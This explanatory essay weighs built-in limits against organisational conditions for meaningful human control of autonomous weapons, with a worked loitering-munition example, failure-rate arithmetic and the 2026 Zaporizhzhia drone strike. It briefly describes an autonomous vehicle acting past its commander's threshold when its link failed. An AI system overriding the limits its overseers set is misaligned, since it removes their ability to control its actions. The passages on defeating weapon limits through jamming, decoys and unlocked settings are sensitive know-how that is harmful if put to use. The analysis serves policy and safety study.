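# Built-in limits and social conditions for meaningful human control of weapons

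## What meaningful human control means and two ways to secure it

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, remain in charge of the use of force and answerable for it. The phrase is used mainly in the debate on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that also covers landmines and incendiary weapons. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

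Most participants accept that some human control is necessary but disagree about what produces it. One approach is to engineer weapons so that they cannot strike certain things, leave a certain area or run past a certain time. Another relies on people and their organisations to ensure that someone identifiable understands the attack, takes responsibility for it and can say no.

### Weapons, software and loops

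An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a human carrying out those steps. States have not agreed on an international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the working definitions are similar. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft before the UN's group of experts, uses the verbs "identify, select, and engage", while the Pentagon's definition uses only "select" and "engage". Adding "identify" means a weapon must meet one more condition before any rule applies to it, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records the concern that this would narrow the scope.

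The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) explains that, after activation, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics it treats as matching a target. The person who launched it therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

An autonomous weapon does not need advanced AI. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself can count as autonomous, while even a far more sophisticated drone does not if a pilot picks every target. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's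 *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* puts the dividing line at the judgement about targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, so these definitions may change.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide; it does not apply force. Human control can fail here too, because a person may approve whatever the software recommends. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's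 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

People often sort these arrangements by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can override it. With a human off the loop (the paper uses "out of the loop"), the machine selects targets and delivers force with no human input.

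The labels identify who can formally act, but not whether that person has meaningful control. Firlej and Taeihagh compare two weapons that both choose their own targets after a human has set the initial frame. Nobody can override Weapon A, while a human can override Weapon B but has very little time to do so. Weapon B has a human on the loop, but whether she controls anything depends on how much time she has and what she can see. A human in the loop may also have little control. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's remark that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement.

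### Where the phrase came from

The adjective "meaningful" entered the debate to deal with this emptiness. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons for legality, criticised UK policy in *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April. The British government had just told parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them using its own sensors. It added that this would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The two statements were consistent only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36 observed that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and that this alone is not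 enough.

The group asked instead for control over each individual attack, with three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aim, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

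Other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which made it unclear what humans had to control. In 2014, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), listed three possibilities: the weapon system, its critical functions, or the attack. A well-built weapon used in a badly planned attack would meet a requirement for control over the weapon but not one for control over the attack.

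The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, developed the campaigners' idea most fully in a 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control whatsoever is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not provide the control needed. They treat the boundary of acceptable control as open to negotiation, and say the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the required control still has to be defined.

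Their own list has four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes argue that a weapon's technical qualities cannot ensure control on their own. Predictability also depends partly on where the weapon operates. The same munition with the same software is more predictable over open sea than over a town, and someone has to know which of the two is below it. They therefore spread control across design and training before a war, the attack itself, and accountability afterwards.

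They also insist that human control apply to each individual attack, which matters whenever a weapon searches a wide area. If "attack" can mean a whole operation, one decision at the start can authorise every strike that follows, even though the commander knows almost nothing about any particular one. They do not settle how large an attack may be, in kilometres or hours.

Two American analysts, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), argued in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a definition of meaningful human control is useless if it condemns weapons that armies already use without controversy. They counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defensive systems that engage incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft faster than a person could. Their main criticism was of a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, which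 demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

What, then, does the word exclude? Horowitz and Scharre use a thought experiment that was already in circulation. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but has no idea at what or why. Compare a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. He too relies entirely on what sensors and computers report. The difference is that he combines that report with what he knows of the missile, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this engagement is lawful. From such cases they derive three elements of meaningful human control:

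1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that control over its use is effective.

The last element combines engineering and organisation, and the other two need both as well. Sufficient information depends as much on an intelligence staff that passes on what it knows as on sensors and a readable display. A conscious decision requires a weapon that waits for one and a work schedule that leaves time to make it. Horowitz and Scharre's list of the Pentagon's measures for controllable weapons includes safeties in hardware and software, time constraints and protection against tampering, along with training, doctrine and clear procedures for switching functions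 on and off. All the influential early accounts of meaningful human control included both technical and institutional elements, and the two approaches differ in which they emphasise.

### What the law asks, and who answers

Control matters partly because international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, places obligations on people. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians.

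Proportionality is the hardest of these to write into software. Article 36 argued that nobody can state the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive relative to military advantage, so each application requires a moral judgement, and the law develops as people make and dispute these judgements. Horowitz and Scharre report disagreement about what this implies. Some see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that armies comply with existing rules. Others want it to be a separate rule, so that a weapon would be illegal without it even if every strike were otherwise lawful.

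The most common reason for taking the stronger position is concern about a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because no one controlled it or could foresee it. Horowitz and Scharre cite a real case, the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq War and killed their pilots. People built, tested and deployed the system, but on this argument its operator did not choose the targets it hit in error. Not everyone agrees that the gap is real. Roff and Moyes think much of it closes if lawyers treat the weapon as a tool and the commander as its user, with stricter rules on recklessness or dereliction of duty where existing ones fall short.

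### One rule in two forms

To compare the two approaches, suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars that keep moving. She has four loitering munitions, small aircraft that each carry a warhead, circle an area until their sensors detect a target, and then dive into it. Her crew loads a target profile for one type of radar, a 10 km by 10 km area, and a two-hour time limit, then launches the munitions.

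In this scenario, the commander has authorised up to four strikes within 100 square kilometres over the next 120 minutes, but nobody has picked out a particular radar. The munitions are therefore autonomous under the working understanding of the UN's experts. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, that understanding covers a weapon that determines for itself which objects to engage within a class of targets, as distinct from one directed at "a particular formation that the personnel identified". The commander may still meet all three of Horowitz and Scharre's elements if her intelligence on the area is fresh and her crew knows how the sensor behaves.

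If the box contains a hospital and a rule forbids strikes within 500 metres of it, the forbidden circle covers about 0.8 square kilometres, less than one per cent of the box's area.

In one version, the rule is a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates in the munition's software. The munition checks its flight path and the radar's estimated position against the boundary, and breaks off any dive that would cross it. The geofence is a built-in limit, an engineering feature that restricts what a system can do regardless of what its operator wants at the time.

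In the other version the rule is an order. The munition will dive on any radar that fits the profile, so the hospital's safety depends entirely on the crew. They have to know where the hospital is and understand that the order covers tents in a car park as well as the marked building. They apply the order by drawing the box to exclude the hospital, or by waiting. If the commander tells them to launch into a box that includes it, they may invoke the order and refuse. Social conditions make this possible. These are features of an organisation, such as training, authority, time or legal protection, that let a person judge, answer for or refuse an attack.

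Suppose the map is wrong because the hospital moved into a school three kilometres away last week and nobody updated the file. The geofence in all four munitions now protects an empty building and leaves the patients exposed. It can also block a lawful strike if the enemy has parked a radar beside the abandoned site. A crew working under the order might catch the mistake, because they may have heard a radio report or seen ambulances on a drone's video. If they have only the old map, they will make the same error as the software. After launch, knowing about the move helps only if they can still communicate with the munitions.

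Suppose instead that the commander knows about the hospital but misjudges the harm and wants the radar next to it destroyed anyway. The geofence stops the dive, provided that she cannot have it removed. If the coordinates are in a file that her crew loads before each mission, she can order a different file, and the limit then depends on the crew's willingness to object. The fence also doesn't prevent mistakes that nobody foresaw when drawing it, such as striking a column of refugees crossing the box. The order protects the patients only if the crew recognises that the launch is wrong and dares to say so. A crew that expects punishment will probably launch. A crew that feels able to refuse can also refuse to strike the refugees, even though no rule mentioned them.

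Responsibility is also harder to assign when a built-in limit fails. A crew that ignores the order has broken a rule it knew. But if a strike gets through because a geofence has out-of-date coordinates, the fault may lie with whoever kept the map, whoever loaded it or the commander who relied on it. Unless the organisation has made one of them answerable for checking the coordinates, this ordinary mistake creates a responsibility gap. Philosophers have since proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that its actions can be traced back to a person who understands what it does.

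Some measures need both technical design and the right social conditions. An abort button needs a radio link that still works when the enemy is jamming, and a person who is watching, has time to act and has the authority to press it. Suppose the dive takes fifteen seconds and the picture arrives two seconds late. An operator who may abort on her own judgement has thirteen seconds. If she must first ask a superior, or is watching all four munitions at once, the button does not give her meaningful control. Engineers can solve part of the problem by setting what the weapon does when the link is lost. An older US Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves when communications were down. In the radar hunt, such a default would let an enemy end the attack by jamming the link,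 so a commander might well want it switched off.

The sources disagree on whether control requires the ability to abort. Roff and Moyes want some feature for timely intervention, by a human or by another system. Horowitz and Scharre consider a general duty to be able to recall a weapon after launch neither feasible nor in line with precedent, since nobody could ever call back a thrown rock. That precedent is weaker for a munition that circles for two hours. Little on the ground changes in the seconds a rock is in the air, but in two hours a hospital can fill, a road can crowd with cars, and the information that made the launch lawful can go out of date. Like the button, the time limit combines a device with human judgment. A timer ends the flight, but a person chose two hours and needed some ground for believing that what she knew about the box would stay true that long.

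## The case for limits built into the weapon

The main attraction of built-in limits is that people can set them before launch, when they have maps, lawyers and time to think, and the limits still hold when nobody can reach the weapon. A two-hour timer works even if the enemy jams the radio, the crew is exhausted or the commander has lost her temper.

Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some experts think munitions with AI could be safer than older weapons, because they can check what is below before they strike, whereas a shell lands on whatever is there. Whether the experts are right depends on which limits are built in and how those limits fail.

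### Six limits and how they fail

A target profile restricts what a weapon may strike, and it depends on sensors. Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, microphones and ground vibrations and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Adding a camera may separate the two, and requiring every sensor to agree makes false matches even rarer. But a tank barely shakes soft ground, so a crew that required a vibration reading there would miss real tanks and might sensibly switch that sensor off.

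Enemies can also fake a match. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) gives the example of a ground robot whose software reports 95 per cent confidence that it is facing an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the sensor reading fits the model's training, so it doesn't show whether the target really is an enemy truck if the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs or fog makes every vehicle look like a truck.

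A geofence restricts where a weapon may fly or strike. It needs a correct map and a good estimate of the weapon's position, and jamming satellite navigation can ruin that estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that lose the satellite signal and correct their position by recognising landmarks such as crossroads. In the radar hunt, if a munition's estimate of its position is off by 600 metres, its software can calculate that a dive onto the hospital is outside the 500-metre circle. Engineers can program the munition to widen the circle as its uncertainty grows, or to give up the attack, but then jamming can stop it.

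A time limit needs only a clock, and clocks rarely fail. The assumption behind the chosen hours is more likely to fail. Wood suggests sending his anti-tank weapon out at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers have gone home. That may work for most of the year, but at harvest farmers often drive their combines after dark.

A cap on engagements limits how many times a weapon can strike, and a physical cap is the most dependable. A loitering munition with one warhead can strike only once, and Wood notes that a weapon with a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building. A software cap needs a counter, and if it covers several weapons, they also need a communication link. If the commander allows a total of two strikes across her four munitions and jamming cuts them off from each other, they must either all stop or risk making four strikes.

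A lock on mission parameters fixes the other settings at launch or lets only someone with the right key change them. An intruder or insider may defeat the lock if the key is not secure or the software offers a way around it. Even a lock that works as intended can cause harm if the crew learns that the hospital has moved but cannot update the map. Wood applies a similar principle to the weapon's software, excluding weapons that keep learning in the field because people would no longer have ultimate control over their programs.

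Deactivation and self-destruction limit how long a weapon remains dangerous, the first by making it inert and the second by blowing it up. An expired timer, a low battery or a lost link can trigger either one. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a drone that normally confirms a target through its camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If jamming leaves only the drone's own camera and software, she suggests, it may have to withdraw. Self-destruction relies on batteries, fuzes and circuits that must still work after a rough flight. Warheads can fail even on impact. Some of the Russian drones that attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 did not detonate, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Even when self-destruction works, a munition that explodes over a town drops fragments on it.

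Combining limits helps most when they depend on different components. If the same camera finds targets and recognises the landmarks used for the geofence, fog can disable both functions.

### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

Each of these limits deals with one thing, such as place or time, while the lawfulness of a strike usually depends on several facts together. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to write the rules of war into software. He hoped robots with such restraints might obey the law more reliably than soldiers do. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype.

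The governor is a separate module between the weapon and the software that plans an attack. It intercepts any proposal to use lethal force and checks it against a list of constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may fire). Each constraint has a logical form that software can evaluate. If the proposal would break a constraint, the governor blocks it, alerts the operator to the possible violation, and notifies the planning software, which can then look for another plan.

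Suppose the commander's munitions carried a governor with two rules: no strike within 500 metres of a hospital, and no strike on a radar that is not transmitting. The planning software proposes a dive at a radar 300 metres from the hospital. The governor blocks the dive, the software selects a radar two kilometres away, and the crew sees a message about the hospital rule if the link is up. But the governor relies entirely on sensor data. If the software has mistaken a weather station for an air-defence radar, the plan can pass both rules. The governor can also block an attack that the operator wants, which makes it an early version of a machine that refuses orders.

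Arkin's other main component, the responsibility advisor, addresses who is responsible for the shots a governor permits, which the governor does not settle. Before the mission starts, the advisor identifies who bears ultimate responsibility for deploying the robot and tells the operator. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) reports a prototype. Arkin's abstract, which FoAM's *robot ethics* reproduces, lists two further parts: behaviours designed with ethical constraints from the outset, and emotion-like functions that adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical act.

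Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for review after the action. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from engaging targets illegally. This implies that soldiers could still bypass the governor, so even this highly technical proposal relies on a lawyer to read the message and a superior to act on it. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the design. He had handed in the project and heard little back.

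### Decisions recorded in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander records what an autonomous system may and may not do during a period when nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide for themselves. Devitt intends it for situations where many systems act at once, where systems act too fast for a person to follow, or where systems do so little for so long that people stop paying attention.

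The directive comes at the end of a long process in which the commander works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They slow down fast events, such as a cyber counterattack, and speed up slow ones, such as an undersea patrol, so that a person can follow and judge each choice. The directive describes the system and its weak points, the terrain and weather that suit it, the missions and parameters the commander authorises, and the legal obligations that apply. It records her goals, her tolerance of risk and who is responsible for what. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep for later review.

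For the radar hunt, a directive signed by a named major might allow the munitions to search farmland but not villages. It might also cut the two-hour limit to 30 minutes if the latest pictures of the area are more than a day old.

Her signature would mean little if she did not understand what she was signing. Devitt holds that a commander is responsible only if she acts freely, knows the relevant facts and can judge them. If someone gave her only partial information to suit an agenda, she is not fully responsible, much as a patient whom doctors have misled has not validly consented. She needs to know the system intimately, and her superiors need to understand its key decision points. Devitt suggests that her superiors should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

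Devitt acknowledges that the medical version has had limited success. Advance care directives have existed since the 1970s and have helped some people, such as patients with dementia, but she cites extensive evidence that they make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed beforehand, and war is at least as unpredictable. She responds that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that a machine will not revise what its commander agreed. That can be a problem if the hospital has moved since the major signed, because the machine would still follow the old terms.

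Devitt calls this kind of arrangement "meaningful human command", because the commander stays responsible without constant direct control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the phrase more loosely in *Meaningful Human Command*. They start from mission command, in which a superior sets an operation's purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. In their proposal, a subordinate can be a machine, which may pass parts of its task to other machines. They argue that continuous supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can disrupt, and that direct human control loses the speed that makes autonomy useful.

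In their fictional example, an unmanned vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has ordered it to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when she hears of it.

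Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show, and for an ambulance they are probably right. But the 5 per cent threshold stopped restraining the vehicle as soon as the link failed, which is when a built-in limit matters most. If a munition may cross a geofence because its software calculates that the commander would have wanted it to, the geofence no longer protects anyone. For weapons, Devitt's version is closer to a built-in limit, since her systems carry out orders only within the parameters of the directive.

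### Wood's argument that limits preserve control

Wood argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can watch or override it after launch. He assumes that its users are trying to obey the law. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody fully controls outcomes. Wind can carry a bullet off course, and nobody can predict exactly where a grenade's fragments will go, but the soldier still controls the weapon.
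2. Control must therefore concern the process that a person sets in motion. She has to understand it well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do.
3. She can have this kind of control without supervising the process. Armies use anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery, and few people think these are inherently immoral.
4. With an autonomous weapon, she exercises control by choosing its hardware, the place and time of the attack, and the targeting parameters. Each choice rules out some of the things that the weapon could otherwise do.
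5. If she makes these choices competently, the strikes that follow carry out her intention. The weapon extends her will, and she remains responsible for what it does.

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control requires a human only in the policy loop. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that sometimes confuses tanks with bulldozers. The soldier launches it at night to reduce the risk, but it hits a bulldozer anyway. Wood thinks the soldier controlled the weapon and answers for the result, because he knew it might hit a bulldozer and chose to launch it.

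This conflicts with the tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the relevant human reasons. Wood's counterexample is an office thermostat. Its owner sets it to 72°F, forgetting that a visiting colleague needs a warmer room for a medical condition. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but its owner still controls it, and the fault is his for forgetting. Wood adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to track reasons.

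The comparison with accepted weapons, which Horowitz and Scharre also drew, is the strongest part of the case. Extending it from grenades to loitering munitions has the same weakness as the thrown-rock precedent, because far more can change in two hours than in a few seconds. A soldier throwing a grenade has also usually just looked at where it will land. Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the time and distance between release and impact increase, but he doesn't say when they would stop being enough.

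Wood contrasts weapons that extend the will with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over their judgement. His main example is decision-support software. Someone who sees a machine's recommendation before forming her own view will tend to interpret everything else in light of it, and if she believes the machine judges better than she does, she will defer to it. So on his account, a person can have more control over a weapon nobody supervises than over strikes she approves one by one. He adds that not all decision-support software has this effect, and that design and training make a difference.

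The distinction depends as much on how people use a machine as on what kind of machine it is. If the commander loads the manufacturer's standard profile and accepts a search box drawn by planning software, she has offloaded her will before launch, even though the weapon never recommends anything. Wood's conclusion holds only for users who do the careful planning he describes.

### How far the limits reduce the risk

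Wood gives no failure rates, so invented numbers may help show how much a limit can achieve. Suppose each square kilometre of the commander's box contains on average 0.2 civilian objects that look like the target radar to the munitions' sensors, and the software wrongly matches 5 per cent of them. The expected number of false matches is the density times the area times the error rate, which for the full 100 square kilometres is 0.2 × 100 × 0.05, or one.

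If false matches occur independently at a fixed average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of having none is then e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. Shrinking the box to 10 square kilometres reduces the expected number to 0.1 and the chance of at least one to about 10 per cent.

| Invented setting | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
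|---|---|---|
| 100 km², one look at each object | 1 | 63% |
| 10 km², one look at each object | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 km², two independent sensors that must agree | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 km², three independent looks at each object | 2.9 | 94% |

The last row shows why the time limit matters. A munition that circles for two hours may examine the same object several times, and each look is another chance to misidentify it. In practice, an object that passes as harmless once will often do so again, so the true figure probably lies between 63 and 94 per cent. The figure in the sensor row is too favourable for a similar reason, since a good decoy may fool both sensors at once.

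Limits also reduce the commander's chance of hitting real targets. If she does not know which tenth of the area hides a particular radar, the smaller box has only a one in ten chance of containing it. If two sensors work independently and each recognises 90 per cent of real radars, both will recognise only 81 per cent. The smaller box is worth using only if her intelligence staff can tell her where to draw it. She also needs the 5 per cent figure to come from realistic tests, and the 0.2 figure from people who know what is in that countryside this week.

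An engagement cap works differently, because it limits repeated mistakes but does nothing to prevent the first. Suppose all the radars have left and only look-alikes remain. If the four warheads are the only limit, she should expect about one wrong strike. With a cap of one, the expected number falls to 0.63, but the chance of at least one wrong strike is still 63 per cent.

A cap on strikes helps more when real targets are present or when an error repeats itself. If the munitions would find three real radars and one false match in random order, a cap of one reduces the chance of hitting the wrong object to one in four, but leaves at least two radars standing. If a faulty software update makes every look-alike register as a match, all four munitions could hit civilian objects unless a cap of one lets the crew examine the first strike before anyone authorises another.

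### Objections and replies

Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that anyone can turn the law of war into code, and proportionality in particular has no obvious threshold for a program like Arkin's governor to apply. Defenders of built-in limits can answer that the weapon need not judge proportionality, because the commander weighs the expected harm before launch and the limits keep the attack close to the situation she assessed. This answer is good for a twenty-minute search of an empty valley but much weaker for a long search near a town, because the facts behind her judgement may change while the munitions are in the air. Devitt makes a similar point about an archer, whose control over an arrow depends partly on how long it flies and what might disturb it on the way.

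Whoever controls the settings can also loosen them. Wood replies by assuming good faith. He argues that if we suppose people will ignore the rules, there is no point in discussing which rules to have. This argument is too hasty, because a commander who widens the box may be neither a criminal nor a careful planner. She may have lost two vehicles that morning and be in a hurry.

Engineers have better replies, such as requiring two people with separate keys for any change and keeping a log that the crew cannot erase. They can also build limits into the hardware. A weapon with a range of five miles, to use one of Wood's examples, will not attack a city fifty miles away. Nobody can change that range from a keyboard five minutes before launch. But physical limits are crude, and a hospital's coordinates still have to be in a file that somebody can edit.

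A limit does not by itself make anyone responsible for a strike, as with the geofence with outdated coordinates. Wood would say that a commander who knew the risk when she launched is responsible for the result, and a responsibility advisor or a signed directive could provide evidence that she knew. This works fairly well for errors she could foresee, like the bulldozer, but badly for a software flaw she had no way of discovering.

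Signatures can also lead to unfair blame. Devitt describes a "cooked apple", an otherwise competent soldier who takes the blame even though her small role in a complex system left her without the awareness or power to act. A signature makes it easy to find someone to blame, but the blame is fair only if the signer had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

### The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia

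On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer of the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once it was close. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

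The claim that no human chose the final target rests on Ukrainian evidence. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks found cameras and small computers but no antennas. Meduza adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The missing antenna rules out steering by radio, but it does not prove that the software selected targets, because some drones in this war fly to preset coordinates and others receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. Ukrainian officials offered stronger evidence from the computer, which they said was not encrypted and contained terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

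Nvidia confirmed that the Times's photographs show its Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but it is available through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The photographed computers came from two drones that did not explode, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article. The deaths and the make of those computers are confirmed. The Ukrainian finding that the drone that killed the civilians chose its own target is well supported, but outsiders have not publicly verified it.

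If the finding is right, the outcome depended entirely on the petrol station, terrain images and propane-tank profile that people chose before launch. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these experimental drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. So the target profile may have been exactly what its makers wanted. A narrow profile makes a weapon more selective, but attacking the targets it selects can still be unlawful.

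Wood assumes that users act in good faith, which excludes those who deliberately target civilians, but his account of responsibility still applies to them. Whoever chose the station and loaded the profile used the drone to extend their will, and they are responsible for the deaths even though the drone missed the tanks. Meduza's report does not name that person, and the settings on a captured computer can show a decision without identifying who made it.

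Once the drone was in the air, nobody could call it off. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* reports that the victims were sheltering when it hit the wall. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, notes that a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, even from far away. That chance is lost without a pilot, though a drone that flies blindly to coordinates doesn't offer it either.

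The Slovenian report adds that people in Zaporizhzhia have begun to hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that the drones' software will not recognise the shape. If the software finds no match, the drone may turn away, dive anyway or look for something else, depending on another setting.

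## The case for conditions that let people take responsibility and refuse

A built-in limit holds a weapon to what people decided beforehand. It offers no protection if they decided wrongly, as whoever sent the Zaporizhzhia drone to a petrol station did, or if the facts have since changed. Those who put social conditions first therefore treat control as something that people in an organisation exercise. A weapon's features can help them, like a readable display, or hinder them, like a slow video link. But someone still has to understand the attack, answer for it and be able to stop it, and on this view no feature of the weapon can replace that person.

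### Control without a hand on the trigger

Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes, returned to it in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, after a Vienna conference on regulating autonomous weapons. She uses "control" to mean the rules and processes that people create to manage the use of force. She complains that diplomats, academics and campaigners have come to read it as physical control, with a person pressing a button for every shot. She says it never meant that, because nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether a stone from a sling or a nuclear missile.

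Wood starts from the same fact about released weapons, but he locates control in one user's choice of weapon, place, time and target, while Roff locates it in a military's system of authority. She borrows two terms from American doctrine: positive control, the assurance that forces carry out authorised instructions, and negative control, the prevention of unauthorised use. A commander with authority to use force may delegate parts of the job, and for Roff the real dispute about autonomous weapons is over which parts. She doesn't say what the limit is, which matters because an army could follow its own procedures perfectly while handing nearly everything to a machine.

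She is more persuasive when she argues that insisting that a human pull the trigger leads people to prefer an unguided mortar fired by a soldier to a more accurate autonomous weapon, even if the mortar kills more civilians.

The researcher Merel Ekelhof, who talked to more than 50 people involved in military targeting, shows how little the person who fires a weapon may decide. In ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she describes an F-16 pilot ordered to destroy a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, at night and in heavy rain. Before take-off he receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target.

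The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. He can't see the compound through the cloud, and nobody expects him to. The computer suggests the best moment for release, he presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. He does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law.

The pilot's role is uncomfortably close to that of the person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Ekelhof says one could argue either way, since the pilot does expect a particular effect on a target he knows about. But she thinks this is the wrong argument to have, because people set the objectives, approved the target, estimated the civilian harm and imposed restrictions long before the flight, sometimes before anyone had chosen a weapon. She calls this distributed control, and asks how the whole organisation keeps control of its important targeting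 decisions. Her 2019 article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, repeats the complaint that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice.

In the radar hunt, distributed control would cover the analyst who reported radars in the box, the officer who keeps the hospital map, the lawyer who reviewed the plan, the commander and the crew. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* adds the engineers who chose the training data and laid out the crew's screen. It describes operators as having, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved. They can guide the weapon, watch it and end an engagement, but they get tired and overloaded, and the weapon may act faster than they can. The article therefore argues that states should specify who exercises judgement, where and when, instead of promising "human control" in general.

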